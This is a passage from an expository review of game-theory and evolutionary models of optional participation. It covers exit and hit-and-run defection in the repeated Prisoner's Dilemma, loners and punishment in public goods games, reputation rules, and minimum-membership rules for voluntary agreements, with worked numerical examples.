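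Chen and colleagues also removed strategies from the simulation to see which ones cooperation depended on. Without OD-TFT, DO-OFT and a close variant of OD-TFT, the cooperation rate fell from 93.9 to 71.5 per cent. It fell to 40.2 per cent when they then removed every strategy that differs from OD-TFT or DO-OFT after one outcome, and to 26.2 per cent when they also removed those that differ after two. The three leading classes make up less than 1 per cent of all strategies, but many similar strategies evidently work fairly well too. The option to abstain also need not be reliable. When a failed attempt to abstain made the player repeat its previous move, cooperation dropped sharply only once more than 90 per cent of attempts failed.

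### The defector that moves on

This punishment works because the defector has to face the same group again. If it can leave, it may never be punished. Suppose players play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. After each round, outside events split one pair in ten, so partners who want to stay together play ten rounds on average. Everyone cooperates with each new partner until that partner defects.

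If nobody can leave, a defector gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, because its partner retaliates. Over ten rounds it gets 12, while cooperating would have brought 20. If players can leave and immediately find a new partner, the defector gets 3 from a new partner each round, for a total of 30.

*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) proves that if players find new partners at once, and new partners know nothing about each other's past, there is no equilibrium in which everybody cooperates at the first meeting. If everybody did, a "hit-and-run" player, who defects and then leaves, would earn the highest payoff in the game in every round. The paper gives the examples of workers who shirk, quit and find another employer, and borrowers who default and move to another city. A software agent that can open a new account in seconds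 could do this even more easily.

The option to leave also weakens anyone who tries to steer a partner through rewards and punishments. In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some strategies force a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. They do this by offsetting gains in some rounds with losses in later ones. Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, proved that if the other player can leave after any round, the relation must balance on average within each round, because the other player may leave before the offsetting rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the controlling player must then cooperate with the same probability in every round, regardless of earlier play. Even then, it can only fix a relation that also involves how long the partnership lasts. This limits players who want to enforce fair treatment as well as extortionists.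 Kangas does not model rematching, so the result applies only within one partnership.

### What removes the gain from moving on

Moving on pays because a new partner is as good as an old one. Anything that makes the early rounds of a partnership worse, or delays them, reduces the gain. The table continues the example above and gives average payoffs per round:

| Arrangement | Cooperator | Defector that keeps moving |
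|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| New partners defect for one round before cooperating | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| New partners defect for two rounds before cooperating | 1.81 | 1.60 |
| A round without a partner or income after every separation | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| New partners see past defections three times in four, and respond by defecting | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The slow start in the second and third rows is known as a trust-building phase. Both players defect during it, but they build trust by staying together anyway. A defector now gets only 1 from the first meeting, so its best plan is to wait until the partner begins to cooperate, then defect and leave.

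One round of waiting is not enough to deter defection in this example. The defector earns 1 and then 3, which averages 1.95 per round after allowing for pairs that split before the second round. The cooperators average 1.90, because they spend a tenth of their rounds waiting. With two rounds of waiting, a defector averages less than the cooperators, even if it defects later in the partnership. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) derives the minimum wait in general, which depends on the benefit of cooperation and on how long partnerships last. Cooperators also have to wait again each time outside events split them up, and in the example two rounds of waiting lower their average payoff by 0.19 per round.

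Making players wait for a new partner deters defection without any deliberate slow start. If a player without a partner earns nothing for a round, a defector alternates between 3 and 0 and averages 1.5. Cooperators also sit idle, but only about once in eleven rounds. Economists have used unemployment in the same way to explain why workers don't shirk. But if the idle round is worth more than about 0.78, defecting and moving on earns more than cooperating, even though 0.78 is less than the payoff from mutual defection. This is one reason why a good fallback can undermine cooperation in repeated games.

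Visible records address the problem more directly. In the example, a new partner who sees the record and defects holds the defector to a payoff of 1. Moving on stops being worthwhile once new partners see the record more than half the time, and cooperators lose nothing. The records can be quite crude. In *Voluntarily separable repeated Prisonerʼs Dilemma with reference letters* (Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki, 2012), partners can issue letters confirming only that the partnership reached cooperation. Partners were willing to provide the letters even when doing so somewhat reduced their own payoffs, and the letters shortened the trust-building phase. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) shows that strangers can sustain cooperation after observing a few of each other's past actions, but also that a small number of players committed to a fixed behaviour destabilises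 the schemes proposed earlier.

### Who is looking for a partner

Leaving can also discourage defection without a slow start, a penalty for searching or a record of past play, if many of the players looking for a partner are defectors. This happens when cooperators use a strategy called Out-for-Tat. They cooperate with every new partner, stay after mutual cooperation and otherwise leave instead of retaliating.

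*Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) tested whether the option to leave can support cooperation by itself. Each player either always cooperates or always defects, either leaves or stays after a partner cooperates, and either leaves or stays after a partner defects, which makes eight possible strategies. Payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Players die at random, and newcomers tend to copy those with high payoffs.

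When the simulation started with trusting cooperators who never left a partner, defectors soon exploited them by staying with cooperators and leaving other defectors. As the trusting cooperators died out, the defectors had fewer players to exploit. Out-for-Tat players then took over because they lost only one round to each defector and formed lasting partnerships with one another.

The result is a stable mixture of Out-for-Tat players and defectors, provided that players live long enough. With these payoffs the formulas require an expected lifetime of about 7.5 rounds. At 20 rounds, they give the following picture:

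| | Out-for-Tat | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole population | 91% | 9% |
| Share of players looking for a partner | 61% | 39% |

Defectors are over four times as common among players looking for a partner as in the whole population, because nobody stays with them. A player who cheats a good partner and leaves therefore has a 39 per cent chance of meeting a defector next. Mutual cooperation occurs in 86 per cent of pairs, and players average 2.82 per round, close to the 3 that full cooperation would bring. Random changes of strategy lower these figures, and mutual cooperation averaged 68 per cent when 5 per cent of newcomers picked a strategy at random. With lifetimes of intermediate length, the population could also get stuck in general defection for long periods.

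A penalty for searching for a new partner doesn't change the conclusion, since defectors separate more often and so incur it more often. Khodarinova and Webb likewise found stable mixtures of defectors and conditional cooperators in their model, where a player that leaves lives alone.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found a related mixture in which nobody has to be a permanent defector. Some players cooperate at once, while others defect for one round as a trust-building phase before cooperating. When the two types meet, the cautious player exploits the trusting one and the pair breaks up, while pairs of the same type stay together. In their numerical example, a population is stable if about 88 per cent of those looking for a partner cooperate at once. It also earns more than an all-cautious population, because most new pairs skip the trust-building phase. The cautious minority protects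 the majority from hit-and-run defection by making it risky to abandon a good partner.

Not all of these mixtures survive when players can use more complicated strategies. Izquierdo and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious player can invade the mixture of Out-for-Tat players and permanent defectors. It does as well as a defector at the first meeting, and when two cautious players meet, they start cooperating in the second round. *Conditional Dissociation. Cyp+By* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo) describes an earlier, richer version of the model in which players choose among 18 strategies and can retaliate as well as leave. Out-for-Tat players and defectors again supported most of the cooperation, while tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, remained rare. In *Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation*, Leung and Turrini (2024) ask whether learning agents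 develop such leaving rules on their own.

### Leaving compared with retaliation

A model in which players cannot retaliate makes the option to leave look good, because leaving is cooperators' only defence. Graser and colleagues tested the option harder by comparing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with and without leaving when players could retaliate. In both versions, players could base their moves on the whole history of the partnership. Strategies were small programs that could grow more complex through random changes. Players found new partners immediately and had no information about them.

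Although these conditions favour hit-and-run defection, the option to leave increased cooperation. Graser and colleagues varied the benefit of receiving cooperation from 1 to 6 times the cost of providing it, and the chance of another round from 1 to 95 per cent. In every combination, cooperation was at least as high when players could leave as when they could not, and on average it was 42 per cent higher. The exact figure means little, as they note, because it depends on the highest benefit they tested. The total payoff also rose, because each act of cooperation in their game adds the same amount to it.

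The way cooperation breaks down is part of the explanation. When everyone cooperates, nobody needs to punish, so players who have lost the ability to punish do just as well as the rest. They can spread by chance, and then defectors can invade. Graser and colleagues compared two strategies that both start with one round of defection and then cooperate. If the partner defects later, one strategy defects for good and the other leaves. While defectors are rare, retaliation hurts them more than leaving does, because it keeps each defector with a partner who no longer cooperates, whereas leaving frees the defector to exploit someone else. Once defectors become more common, those whose partners have left mostly meet one another, so leaving hurts them more than retaliation does. Leaving also lets the remaining cooperators find each other.

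Leaving also did better than retaliating in direct competition, except where defectors were so common that both strategies were already losing to them. A player who leaves one defector will then probably meet another and waste another round of cooperation on it.

The option to leave also helps populations escape from general defection. In the ordinary repeated game, someone has to cooperate first and bear the loss, which is worthwhile only if the partnership is likely to last. If players can leave, a population of permanent defectors can drift into one in which everybody defects and then leaves. In that population, a player who defects but stays loses nothing, and if it meets another who stays, the two can take this as a sign to start cooperating. This way of escaping defection requires no minimum chance of another round.

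### Defectors that avoid cooperators

These models assume that players leave defectors. *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game* (Křivan and Cressman, 2020) compares this rule with other leaving rules in a public goods game where each player always cooperates or always defects, and a group breaks up as soon as any member leaves. Cooperation was highest when the only groups that stayed together were all cooperators or all defectors. This happens if defectors leave any group that contains a cooperator.

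The reason is that defectors who stay with one another are no longer looking for a partner. When players leave every defector, pairs of defectors keep breaking up, and their members go back to look for cooperators. For two players, r = 1.5 and partnerships that last five rounds on average unless someone leaves, the model gives these results:

| Leaving rule | Shortest partnership that allows cooperation | Cooperators in the population |
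|---|---|---|
| Leave if the partner defected | 4 rounds | 75% |
| Leave if the partner made a different move | 2 rounds | 97% |

Intolerant defectors are not necessary in pairs, because the outcome is the same if cooperators leave defectors and defectors stay with one another. But a payoff-seeking defector would stay with a cooperator for as long as possible and leave another defector in the hope of finding a cooperator. Izquierdo and colleagues proved that this is the best leaving rule for defectors in their model. Křivan and Cressman acknowledge that their equilibria may not survive once leaving rules can evolve, and that people in experiments seldom leave a cooperator. Their finding is probably less useful for predicting what defectors will do than for running a marketplace, where the operator could slow down rematching for pairs of agents that both defect.

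### The assumptions that decide the sign

Whether the option to leave helps depends first on the comparison. In a compulsory game, patient players who settle on a strategy such as tit-for-tat can cooperate from the first round and get 2 each in the example above. When players can leave and there are no records or search costs, a uniform population needs a slow start and its players get 1.81 each. A designer who can install the same strategy in every agent therefore does worse by letting them leave. Graser and colleagues found a gain because their populations repeatedly fall into general defection, where each player would get only 1, and escape it sooner when players can leave.

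The length of partnerships also matters. Out-for-Tat players need time to recover what they lose to defectors, and below the minimum lifetime only defectors remain. In the simulations of *Partner selection and evolution of out-group avoidance* (2024), agents belonged to two groups, and partnerships within a group tended to last longer. Agents cooperated conditionally within their own group but left outsiders immediately, before seeing what they would do, so there was no cooperation between the groups.

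Finally, in most of these models, a player looking for a partner must accept whoever comes along. If the other side can refuse, a defector gains much less from being free to move. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated groups whose members and applicants knew one another's reputations. Cooperation collapsed when anyone could join, even though players could choose which groups to enter, but it lasted when every member had to approve a newcomer.

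## Mathematical models that combine optional participation with punishment or reputation

Players can also respond to defection by fining the defector, which works even if they will never meet again. But fining usually lowers the punisher's own payoff, which makes it hard to explain how punishment first becomes common.

Suppose five players play the public goods game with r = 3, where contributing costs 1 and each contributor can then pay 0.3 to fine a defector 1. A defector in a group with four punishers gets 2.4 from the pool and loses 4 in fines, so defecting is a bad choice when punishers are common. But a single punisher among four defectors loses 0.4 on its contribution and spends 1.2 on punishing them. It ends with −1.6, compared with −0.4 for a cooperator who doesn't punish.

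Punishers also compete with second-order free-riders, who cooperate but leave the punishing to others. In a group of three punishers, one second-order free-rider and one defector, the free-rider earns 1.4 and each punisher 1.1. Once the defectors have gone, the two types earn the same, so players who don't punish can spread by chance and let defectors back in, as in repeated games.

### How loners let punishers in

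Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, added loners to this game. In their model, 100 players copy those with higher payoffs and very occasionally switch to a random strategy. The game draws five players at a time, and a loner receives σ = 1. If random switches are rare enough, nearly everyone uses the same strategy most of the time, and a newcomer with a different strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The outcome therefore depends on the chance that a single newcomer takes over:

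| Current population | Newcomer | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors | Loner | 25% |
| Loners | Cooperator | 7% |
| Loners | Punisher | 7% |
| Cooperators | Defector | 8% |
| Punishers | Cooperator | 1% |

Defectors, loners and cooperators replace one another in the same cycle as in the game without punishment. But punishers can replace loners as easily as cooperators can, because punishers among loners have nobody to fine and earn the same as cooperators would. If punishers take over, defectors can't invade, and the population changes only when cooperators replace the punishers by luck. The 1 per cent in the last row is any newcomer's chance of taking over a population of 100 when payoffs are equal. Each cycle gives punishers another chance to take over, and once they have, they stay for a long time.

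The compulsory game has no loners to replace the defectors. Cooperators and punishers both earn less than defectors when they first appear, so a population of defectors stays that way. The next table shows the share of time the population spends in each state. The average payoffs follow from these shares, because each player earns 2 when everyone contributes, 1 when everyone abstains and 0 when everyone defects.

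| Version of the game | Punishers | Cooperators | Loners | Defectors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | – | 100% | 0 |
| Voluntary, no punishment | – | 39% | 48% | 13% | 1.3 |
| Voluntary, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Voluntary, punishers also fine loners | 40% | 24% | 28% | 8% | 1.6 |

Too much coercion can reduce cooperation. In the last row, punishers fine loners as well as defectors, and the combined share of the two types of contributor falls from 86 to 64 per cent. A punisher who arrives among loners must then fine four players, which cuts its chance of taking over from 7 to 0.5 per cent. Fining cooperators who fail to punish makes very little difference, because punishers, cooperators and defectors are rarely present together, and without a defector nobody can see who refuses to punish.

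The results depend on population size and on how often players switch strategies at random. Hauert and colleagues explain that they studied a finite population because the corresponding model with an infinite population gives no clear answer. If players switch at random often, punishers can prevail even in the compulsory game, because there is a steady supply of defectors to punish and cooperators who never punish cannot gradually replace the punishers.

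### The payoffs the argument needs

Punishers can become established only after loners replace defectors and contributors then replace loners. Mathew and Boyd (2009) showed in *When does optional participation allow the evolution of cooperation?* that this sequence occurs only with some kinds of public good. They varied how productive larger groups are, whether one participant's consumption leaves less for the others, and whether free-riding or opting out yields more.

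Loners replace defectors only if opting out is better than being in a group where everyone defects. This condition holds when a hunter who joins a party of idlers wastes a day he could have spent in his garden. It fails if hunters bring their kill back to camp, because a defector can then tend his garden all day and still ask for some of the meat. Loners then have no advantage over defectors, even when there is no meat to share. The condition would also fail for a software agent that could run its own jobs at full speed while nominally belonging to a pool of shared computers.

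Contributors replace loners only if a few contributors can do well together. In the model, two contributors earn 2 each, the same as five do. If a project needed at least four contributors, the first four in a population of 100 would all have to be drawn into the same group of five. Any one of them would be in such a group about once in 39,000 draws.

Goods that participants can share without using them up cause a similar problem. Suppose each contribution brings 0.6 to every participant, however many there are. Five contributors still earn 2 each, but two earn only 0.2 each, which is less than the loner's payoff of 1. So the model fits a catch that hunters divide much better than a fortress or an irrigation canal, which take many people to build.

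Loners must also go without the benefits of cooperation, since otherwise opting out is a way to free-ride. They may affect the participants too, which Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) examine in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*. If loners help the group, costly punishment thrives only when there is an incentive to abstain, but if they harm it, punishment can persist even when there is an incentive to take part.

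Cooperation can also fall when the payoff for abstaining (the loner's payoff) is too high. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* adds competition between groups to a model with punishment. Voluntary participation produced more cooperation than compulsory participation only within a certain range of loner's payoffs, and cooperation dropped sharply above that range. In small groups, voluntary participation had no advantage at any loner's payoff.

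### When everyone can punish

The model in *Via Freedom to Coercion* lets only contributors punish. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, removed this restriction, because in some experiments people who contribute little punish those who contribute a lot. Their players cooperate, defect or abstain, and can then fine cooperators, defectors, loners or any combination of them, which makes 24 strategies. The figures below are averages over 100,000 random combinations of payoffs:

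| | No punishment | Only cooperators may punish, and only defectors | Everyone may punish everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| Defectors | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Loners | 48% | 8% | 37% |

Punishment raised cooperation to 87 per cent when only cooperators could use it, but the whole gain disappeared when everyone could, because fines can protect any type of player from the type that would otherwise replace it. Cooperators fined defectors, defectors fined loners (players who abstain), and loners fined cooperators, with roughly nine in ten players of each type doing so.

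The fines that loners impose weaken the original argument most, because they stop cooperation from getting started. Take two cooperators in a group with three loners who fine them, using the same payoffs as before. The cooperators earn 2 each from the game and lose 3 each in fines, so they end with −1. The loners pay 0.6 each to impose the fines and keep 0.4. In this model, loners who fine players outcompete loners who fine no one. Rand and Nowak and, later, Pancotto and colleagues also studied opting out combined with punishment in experiments with people.

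Everyone would gain if nobody punished, but any type that stopped punishing on its own could soon be replaced again. Cooperation rose above 50 per cent in fewer than 2 per cent of the payoff combinations. Where it rose above 65 per cent, the average fine was only 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall, and high returns from the public good also helped. The option to abstain was still useful, because cooperators never did better than defectors in the compulsory game with every kind of punishment.

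García and Traulsen replied in 2012 that the result depends on involving loners in punishment. If loners can neither punish nor be fined, cooperators who punish defectors prevail again, even though defectors can still punish cooperators. The takeover chances above help explain this. Loners can replace defectors, who can't fine them, and contributors can replace loners, who can't fine anyone. Fining cooperators gains defectors little, because cooperators could not have displaced them anyway.

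Which assumption is more realistic depends on who can punish. On a marketplace where any agent can file a complaint against any other, agents that never trade could penalise those that do. If the operator accepted complaints only from the parties to a deal, and only about each other, the marketplace would be closer to García and Traulsen's model.

Their result also requires random switches of strategy to be rare. Hauser, Nowak and Rand, in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, kept the same restriction on loners but made switching more frequent. Defectors then stayed more common than cooperators. Frequent switching keeps producing players who fine cooperators, even when that strategy does badly, and their fines offset the fines on defectors. If switching is very frequent, punishment reduces cooperation, because cooperators and defectors are both fined while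 loners are not.

Punishers may do better if they act together. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019), coordinated punishment emerges even when the model excludes no strategy in advance. But players can also coordinate against cooperators, which limits the arrangement's stability.

### Small penalties from a central authority

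*The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2012) models a game in which a central authority punishes defectors. Players can pay an entry fee to take part or abstain as loners, who pay and receive nothing. A contribution costs the contributor c and benefits only the other participants. The authority has a penalty budget of I per participant, which it divides equally among the defectors. In a group of five, a lone defector therefore pays 5I, but if all five defect, each pays I.

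If c is 1, penalties deter a lone defector when I is above 0.2, but they persuade a player to contribute when everyone else defects only if I is above 1. Between these values, the compulsory game has two stable outcomes, full cooperation and full defection, and the initial share of cooperators determines which one the population reaches. At I = 0.25, for example, the population reaches full cooperation only if at least about 89 per cent of players cooperate at the start.

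When players can abstain, the same small penalty eventually leads to full cooperation from any starting point. Loners replace the defectors and cooperators then replace the loners, as in the cycle without penalties. The penalty only has to deter the occasional defector from exploiting a population of cooperators, not convert a population of defectors. A penalty of c/n is enough for this, where n is the group size. The compulsory game needs a penalty of c to guarantee full cooperation.

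A smaller penalty budget also saves participants money if they have to pay for it. In an example with r = 3 and an entry fee of 0.5 plus I, each player in a cooperative population nets about 1.3 if I is just above 0.2, and 0.5 if I is 1. But the transition can take some time, and the population may swing sharply between abstention, defection and cooperation before it settles.

Rewards work differently, as Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, shows in a full classification of the possible outcomes. The authority now divides its budget among the cooperators. For groups of five with r = 3, c = 1 and an entry fee of 0.5, the formulas give these long-run outcomes:

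| Budget per participant | Penalties, compulsory | Penalties, voluntary | Rewards, compulsory | Rewards, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | All defect | Nearly all abstain | All defect | Nearly all abstain |
| 0.2 to 0.28 | Depends on the start | All cooperate | Some cooperate | Nearly all abstain |
| 0.28 to 1 | Depends on the start | All cooperate | Some cooperate | Some cooperate |
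| Above 1 | All cooperate | All cooperate | All cooperate | All cooperate |

A reward is largest when cooperators are rare, because few players share it. Rewards therefore help cooperation get started but are too small to keep defectors out once most players cooperate. The option to abstain has the same strength and weakness, so combining the two achieves little. Between 0.2 and 0.28, the option to abstain even eliminates the partial cooperation that rewards achieve in the compulsory game. Players are still slightly better off with the option, because the few cooperators in the compulsory game don't produce enough to cover the entry fees.

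The option to abstain reduces the penalties needed only when the authority's capacity to punish is limited. Sasaki and colleagues obtained the same result when the authority punished a single defector as an example, and when each case took up some of its time. If the authority could impose the same fine on every defector, however many there were, the fine would deter either all of them or none. To deter them in this game, it would have to exceed 1 whether or not players could abstain.

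The model also assumes that the authority exists and never punishes cooperators. Everyone who takes part pays the fee, so nobody can free-ride on the cost of punishment. Sasaki leaves open how such an authority would arise, but an operator that already controls access to a marketplace could set one up.

### Reputations that separate abstaining from defecting

Reputation can achieve some of what punishment does, without fines. *Reputation and punishment sustain cooperation in the optional public goods game* (Podder, Righi and Pancotto, 2021) simulated 1,000 players in groups of five. Each group played eleven rounds on average before its members moved to new groups, taking their reputations with them. Each player's reputation was 1, 0 or −1, based on its latest move.

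Cooperators always got 1, and the simulations compared four rules for everybody else. Players saw only the average reputation of the other group members, which made the choice of rule important. The last two columns show what a player would see in two different groups:

| Rule | Defector's reputation | Loner's reputation | Average of two cooperators and two defectors | Average of two cooperators and two loners |
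|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting is worse | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Abstaining is worse | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are neutral | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are bad | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A cautious cooperator contributes if the average is above 0 and abstains otherwise. If the others repeat their moves, contributing earns it 0.8 in the group with two defectors and 2 in the group with two loners, while abstaining earns 1, so it should abstain in the first group and contribute in the second. It does so only under the rule that treats defecting as worse than abstaining. Under the rule that treats abstaining as worse, it makes the wrong choice in both groups, and under the other two rules it makes the same choice in both.

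In the simulations, cooperation rose from about 20 to about 40 per cent of all moves when defecting harmed a player's reputation more than abstaining did. Under the other rules, it stayed at about 20 per cent. Nearly all of the additional cooperators replaced loners, so reputation by itself made the population more productive but hardly reduced defection. Cautious defectors, who defect in groups with a good average reputation and abstain in the rest, used reputations to find cooperators to exploit.

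Podder and colleagues let every type punish every other, as in Rand and Nowak's model. Without reputations, punishment again failed to increase cooperation. When reputations ranked defectors below loners, however, cooperation became the most common move, and few players abstained. Most cooperators never punished anybody, and practically no one punished cooperators. Occasional punishers still mattered, because cooperation fell when there were fewer of the random switches that bring in new punishers.

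Once punishment was available, the rules that gave loners and defectors equal reputations also raised cooperation, though by less. The rule that ranked loners below defectors did not raise cooperation, with or without punishment. A loner's bad reputation doesn't change its own payoff, but it can keep cautious cooperators out of groups where they would have been safe.

These reputations are more reliable than most real ones, because everyone learns every move without error and applies the same rule. Even with perfect information, a badly designed record could hide the difference between opting out and defecting. If a marketplace kept a single count of the jobs each agent did not complete, an agent that declined ten jobs in advance would look the same as one that accepted ten and failed to deliver them.

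## Mathematical models in which outsiders keep the benefits of an agreement

Abstaining restored cooperation in the models above because players who abstained did not receive the public good. A country that stays out of a climate treaty, however, loses very little, because it still benefits from the atmosphere that the members pay to protect.

Economists study this case with a two-stage participation game. In the first stage, each agent decides whether to join an agreement. In the second, the members jointly make a binding decision on whether to contribute. Outsiders keep their own resources.

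### An agreement that stops at two members

Suppose five agents hold one unit each, contributions triple in value (r = 3), and all five agents share the pool equally, whether or not they joined the agreement. Each contribution then gives every agent 0.6 units. If m members contribute, each member gains 0.6m − 1 and each outsider gains 0.6m, compared with when nobody contributes.

| Members | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Total gain |
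|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (does not contribute) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | – | 10 |

A single member would lose 0.4 by contributing, so it keeps its unit. Two members gain 0.2 each, so both contribute. A third agent would get 0.8 by joining but gets 1.2 by staying out. If one of the two members left, the other would stop contributing, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.2. The agreement therefore stops at two members, and the total gain is 4 instead of 10. The three outsiders get 3.6 of that 4.

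The option to stay out causes the free-riding here. If all five agents had to belong to the agreement, they would jointly decide to contribute and gain 2 each. The voluntary agreement is still better than none, since without it nobody would contribute.

Now suppose that only members share the pool, that every member must contribute, and that outsiders get σ = 1 from some other activity. As in the optional games, at least two agents must take part. Each member contributes 1 and gets back 3, a gain of 2, however many members there are. Since an outsider gets only 1, everyone joins and the total gain is 10.

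The result is the same for any σ below 2. Agents join because outsiders get no share of the pool, and the duty to contribute stops them from free-riding once they are members. Without that duty, a member that kept its unit while the other four contributed would gain 2.4 instead of 2.

The comparison assumes that members can exclude outsiders without any loss to themselves and that somebody enforces the duty to contribute. It also assumes that a small agreement is as good for each member as a large one. As Mathew and Boyd's model showed, this last assumption is often false for goods that people can share without using them up, and an agreement to provide such a good might never start.

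### Why bargaining may not help

The Coase theorem holds that people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear, everyone is fully informed and bargaining has no transaction costs. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) object that if bargaining is voluntary, people must also be free not to take part. They add a participation stage before the bargaining, in a model where the group provides a public good either in full or not at all. The outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient one.

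The five-agent example is fragile in a similar way. Any two agents could form the agreement, but each would rather be an outsider. Suppose they cannot arrange who will join, and each joins independently with the same probability. Joining and staying out are equally good when that probability is about 22 per cent. Two or more agents then join only 30 per cent of the time, and the average total gain is 1.4. If joining the talks lowers each agent's payoff by as little as 0.04, the only equilibrium in which all five join with the same probability is the one where nobody joins. Two agents that had already settled on being the members would keep the agreement until that loss reached 0.2.

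*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) reports a laboratory test of Dixit and Olson's game with human participants. The outcome was inefficient, but less so than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly in larger groups. Letting people talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate.

Larger groups do worse in the model that Nöldeke and Peña (2020) study in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*. A good worth 1 to each player requires k contributors, each of whom pays a cost c and gets no refund if too few contribute. Contributing is worthwhile only if the chance of being the decisive contributor is at least c. They proved that, in the best equilibrium where all players use the same strategy, both the chance of success and the average payoff fall as the group grows. With k = 6 and c = 0.2, groups of more than 22 players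 never provide the good. By their formula, groups of any size would sometimes succeed if the cost were below about 0.175.

### Mechanisms that nobody has to join

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' choices into an outcome. Since the 1970s economists have designed mechanisms that lead self-interested participants to provide an efficient amount of a public good, but on the assumption that everyone takes part. Saijo and Yamato (1999), in *A voluntary participation game with a non-excludable public good*, dropped this assumption and found cases in which full participation is not an equilibrium. In their later paper, they extended the result to agents with different resources and preferences. They considered mechanisms that charge each participant according to how much it values the good.

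In one of their examples, two agents start with 3 and 4 units of a private good. If both take part, the first pays 2, the second pays 3, and together they get 5 units of the public good. If the first stays out, the second still pays for 3 units. The first then loses 2 units of the public good, worth about 1.02 to it, but saves its payment of 2. The second can also gain by staying out, by about 0.25. Each agent therefore wants the other to take part alone. The mechanism chooses the right amount of the public good for whoever participates, but it cannot make both agents participate.

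An agent's decision also depends on what it expects the others to do if it refuses to join. In the five-agent example, an agent gains 2 if everyone joins and 2.4 if it alone stays out. If its refusal led one other agent to drop out, it would gain only 1.8, so it would do better to join. Saijo and Yamato show that agents in larger groups have less reason to join, because staying out remains worthwhile even if a larger share of the others drop out. With 30 agents and r still at 3, an agent would gain more by staying out than if everyone joined, even if eight others also stayed out.

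The results of Dixit and Olson and of Saijo and Yamato differ partly because they concern different types of good. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) point out that when a group provides a good either in full or not at all, some equilibria are efficient, and no set of players could all gain by changing their decisions together. If the amount can vary, one agent's refusal to join usually reduces the amount but doesn't stop provision, so agents have less reason to join.

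### Treaties among many countries

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties between states, which no third party can enforce. One model jointly determines the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and what non-signatories do. The other treats the treaty as a repeated game. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

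In the five-agent example, the agreement achieved 40 per cent of the possible gain. If there were a hundred agents and each contribution still brought 0.6 to every one of them, two members would again be enough to make contributing worthwhile, and a third would again lose by joining. The agreement would then achieve only 2 per cent of the possible gain.

This calculation allows only one agreement. If a second were allowed in the original example, two of the three outsiders would gain by forming one once the first was final. Four agents would then contribute, and the remaining outsider would get 2.4. Every agent would want to be that outsider, so each would have a reason to wait. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, let several groups form, each of which correctly predicts what the others will do. In their model, everyone cooperates only in some cases, even with full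 information and binding agreements.

### Agreements that require a minimum membership

Many environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. Under such a rule, an agent whose refusal would stop the agreement can no longer free-ride. The table applies different minimums to the five-agent example. Its last two columns again assume that each agent joins independently with the same probability.

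| Minimum membership | Total gain if exactly that many join | Chance that each agent joins | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (same as no rule) | 4 | 22% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 67% | 5.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 93% | 9.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 100% | 10 |

With a minimum of five, joining cannot hurt an agent. If the others all join, it gets 2 instead of 0, and if any of them refuses, it gets 0 either way. Minimums of three and four allow outsiders, but an agent whose refusal stops the agreement loses 0.8 or 1.4 respectively, compared with 0.2 without a rule, so agents are more likely to join.

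Requiring all five agents to join can be worse than a looser rule, because a single refusal blocks the agreement. Suppose each agent has a 10 per cent chance of refusing for some unrelated reason, such as a dispute at home. All five then join only 59 per cent of the time, and the average total gain is 5.9. A minimum of four would raise that average to 8.5, and agents that were free to join would still want to.

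Agents may also disagree about the minimum. If each is equally likely to end up as an outsider, all of them prefer a minimum of five, which gives an average gain of 2. But an agent sure of being the only outsider would prefer a minimum of four, because it would then get 2.4. In the model of McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015), players vote for the efficient minimum, and an agreement of that size forms. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009), countries also choose the minimum before deciding whether to sign, but only some of them sign.

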